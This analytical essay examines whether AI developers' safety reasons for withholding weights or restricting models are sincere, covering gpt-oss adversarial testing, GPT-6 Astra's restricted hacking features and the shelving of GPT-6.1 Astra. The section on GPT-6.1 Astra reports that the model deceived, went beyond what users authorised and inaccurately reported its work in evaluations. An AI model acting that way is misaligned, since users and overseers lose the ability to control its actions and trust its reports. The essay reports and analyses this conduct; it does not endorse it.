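In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing strategy was not the company's top priority. He was judging OpenAI's policy, not explaining why the company had adopted it. The timing suggests commercial influence, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong open-weight model that attracted worldwide attention.

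OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model twice that summer and gave different reasons. The first time, it said its researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* suggested that a short delay could be worthwhile if it produced a stronger competitor to models from Mistral, DeepSeek and others. The second time, Altman cited safety, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported.

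Altman also called this "new for us". OpenAI had already published the weights of GPT-2, CLIP and Whisper, so he presumably meant publishing the weights of a language model close to the best of its time.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers first retrained the larger one to make it as dangerous as they could, as a hostile user might. They trained it on hacking challenges and on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biological tasks.

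They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. It did worse than o3, which was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets the precautions required at each level of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI published their recommendations, including some it had not adopted.

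This study is much better evidence for a release decision than anything OpenAI published about DALL-E 2's weights. The researchers tested what people could do after removing the safeguards, compared the result with existing models, and used a threshold OpenAI had set earlier. The 2021 GLIDE paper reported something similar on a small scale.

The release is evidence that OpenAI took its stated safety reason for the second delay seriously, since it published the weights once the tests were satisfactory. But a company acting for commercial reasons could have done the same. The models were weaker than OpenAI's best hosted ones, which limited how many sales it would lose, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later. An open release also let it compete for developers who had been turning to DeepSeek and other free models.

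The gpt-oss models produce only text, so their tests don't show whether OpenAI could safely release the weights of a modern image generator. OpenAI has not released those of its GPT Image models.

### Restricted hacking tools in 2026

The main disputes about releases in 2026 were over who could use hosted models, and the developers kept all the weights private. Decisions about access are in one respect better evidence of motive than decisions to withhold weights, because refusing customers usually costs a developer money, while keeping weights private protects its sales.

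In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government about the delay, and that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of such abilities. OpenAI later paused some other work on models.

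On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

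Outsiders could check part of this reasoning. OpenAI had created the framework before it built Astra, so it did not invent the category to justify the restriction. Outsiders could also see that OpenAI treated Astra differently from earlier models. They could less easily judge whether the restrictions were adequate or whether OpenAI had restricted the right features.

OpenAI also had reasons other than public safety. Two of its models had been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was not involved but was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that were. Another such attack would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company was also expected to sell shares to the public. It therefore had reason to look both powerful and responsible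 to investors.

Besides the restriction on hacking tools, OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Repeated restrictions are consistent with both a steady safety policy and a business that sells specialised tools to approved customers.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had begun restricting its Claude Mythos models earlier in the year. It said this was because the first of them was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and defenders needed time to fix their systems. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, on September 1 Anthropic limited a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to selected organisations and launched Claude Fable 5.1 more widely.

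Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restricting Mythos. An exclusive model attracts attention and can help a company win large customers, and limiting access saves scarce computing power. Researchers also suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2. Software companies can test Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities by checking whether the reported flaws are real, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic would have sold the model to everyone if it had had more computing power.

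### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of not releasing

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

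Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially in tasks it would carry out without human help. By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up at least some sales to avoid a risk, whereas withholding the DALL-E 2 weights served both safety and sales.

But the cost was probably limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Businesses would also hesitate to give a model access to their systems if it exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Even a company that cared only about revenue might have shelved it to avoid lawsuits and angry customers.

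Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company concerned about safety would shelve such a model 40% of the time, and one concerned only about revenue would do so 10% of the time. A decision to shelve it would then make the odds of a safety motive four times as high. If the model's unreliability led the revenue-focused company to shelve it 25% of the time, the odds would be only 1.6 times as high.

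The public also could not repeat the tests, because OpenAI never released the model. Shelving a model is a more convincing sign of sincerity than withholding its weights, but it can make the stated reason harder to verify. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision, which it seemed to have made alone, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

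OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 shows that it would sometimes delay or abandon a product when safety tests went badly. This makes its earlier safety claims only somewhat more believable, because by then OpenAI was a much larger company facing more serious risks and closer public attention, and many of the people who had decided how to release DALL-E 2 had left.

### What makes a stated reason testable

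Four things helped outsiders assess these decisions: criteria the developer had set in advance, published results, outside review and a visible disadvantage to the developer. The table compares OpenAI's decisions on each.

| Decision | Criteria set in advance | Published results | Outside review | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping DALL-E 2's weights, 2022 | None published | Violation rate for the hosted service only | Testers advised on the launch, with no published review of the weights | Low, since it protected sales |
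| Keeping GPT-4's design secret, 2023 | None published | None that separated the two reasons | Planned, without names or dates | Low, since it hindered rivals |
| Releasing gpt-oss, 2025 | "High" risk level | Retraining tests and comparisons | Experts reviewed the method | A delay and some risk to sales |
| Restricting GPT-6 Astra's hacking features, 2026 | "Critical" risk level | Rating and a description of the abilities | Government told of the delay | A delay and fewer users of those features |
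| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | An internal safety standard | Outline of two poor results | Apparently none in the decision | Lost or delayed sales |

Criteria set in advance are useful because a company cannot easily adapt them to a decision it has already made. They work best when they also specify what the company will do when a model meets them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra protections after the model reached the "Critical" level, so the level alone did not determine whether the public would get it.

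A company can also change its criteria. Axios reported in its August article on Astra that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as the concern that less careful rivals would continue. But after such a change, outsiders can no longer use the old promise to predict what the company will do, and can only ask whether the company changed it before or after it became inconvenient.

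Published results mostly help show whether a developer's reason is sound, but they need enough detail for others to interpret them. The violation rate OpenAI published for DALL-E 2 lacked that detail. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 companies still often reported evaluations without explaining the methods well enough for others to repeat them.

Outside review can partly make up for that secrecy, since reviewers can see results that would be dangerous to publish. But the developer usually chooses the reviewers and what they can examine. There is no sign, for example, that OpenAI asked DALL-E 2's testers when it would be safe to release the weights.

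The best evidence that a developer's stated reason is sincere is that acting on it costs the developer money, because a company has less reason to invent a concern that reduces its income. This evidence can still mislead, since a delay may improve a product, and a company about to sell shares may gain more from looking careful than it loses in sales. Losing money also does not prove that the reason was sound, because a sincere developer can give up a valuable product on the basis of a bad test.

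It also helps if a company commits to reviewing its decision later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months between the best closed models and open ones of similar ability. Stable Diffusion appeared four and a half months after DALL-E 2. A developer that withholds weights to prevent misuse can therefore expect its marginal-risk argument to weaken fairly soon, and can say in advance when it will review the decision.

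In April 2022, OpenAI could have promised to test the risk of releasing DALL-E 2 by retraining it for harmful uses and comparing it with any similar model that became free to download. The release of Stable Diffusion that August would have triggered the comparison. If OpenAI had found that releasing DALL-E 2 would add little risk, outsiders could have learned much more about its motive by seeing whether it then published the weights.
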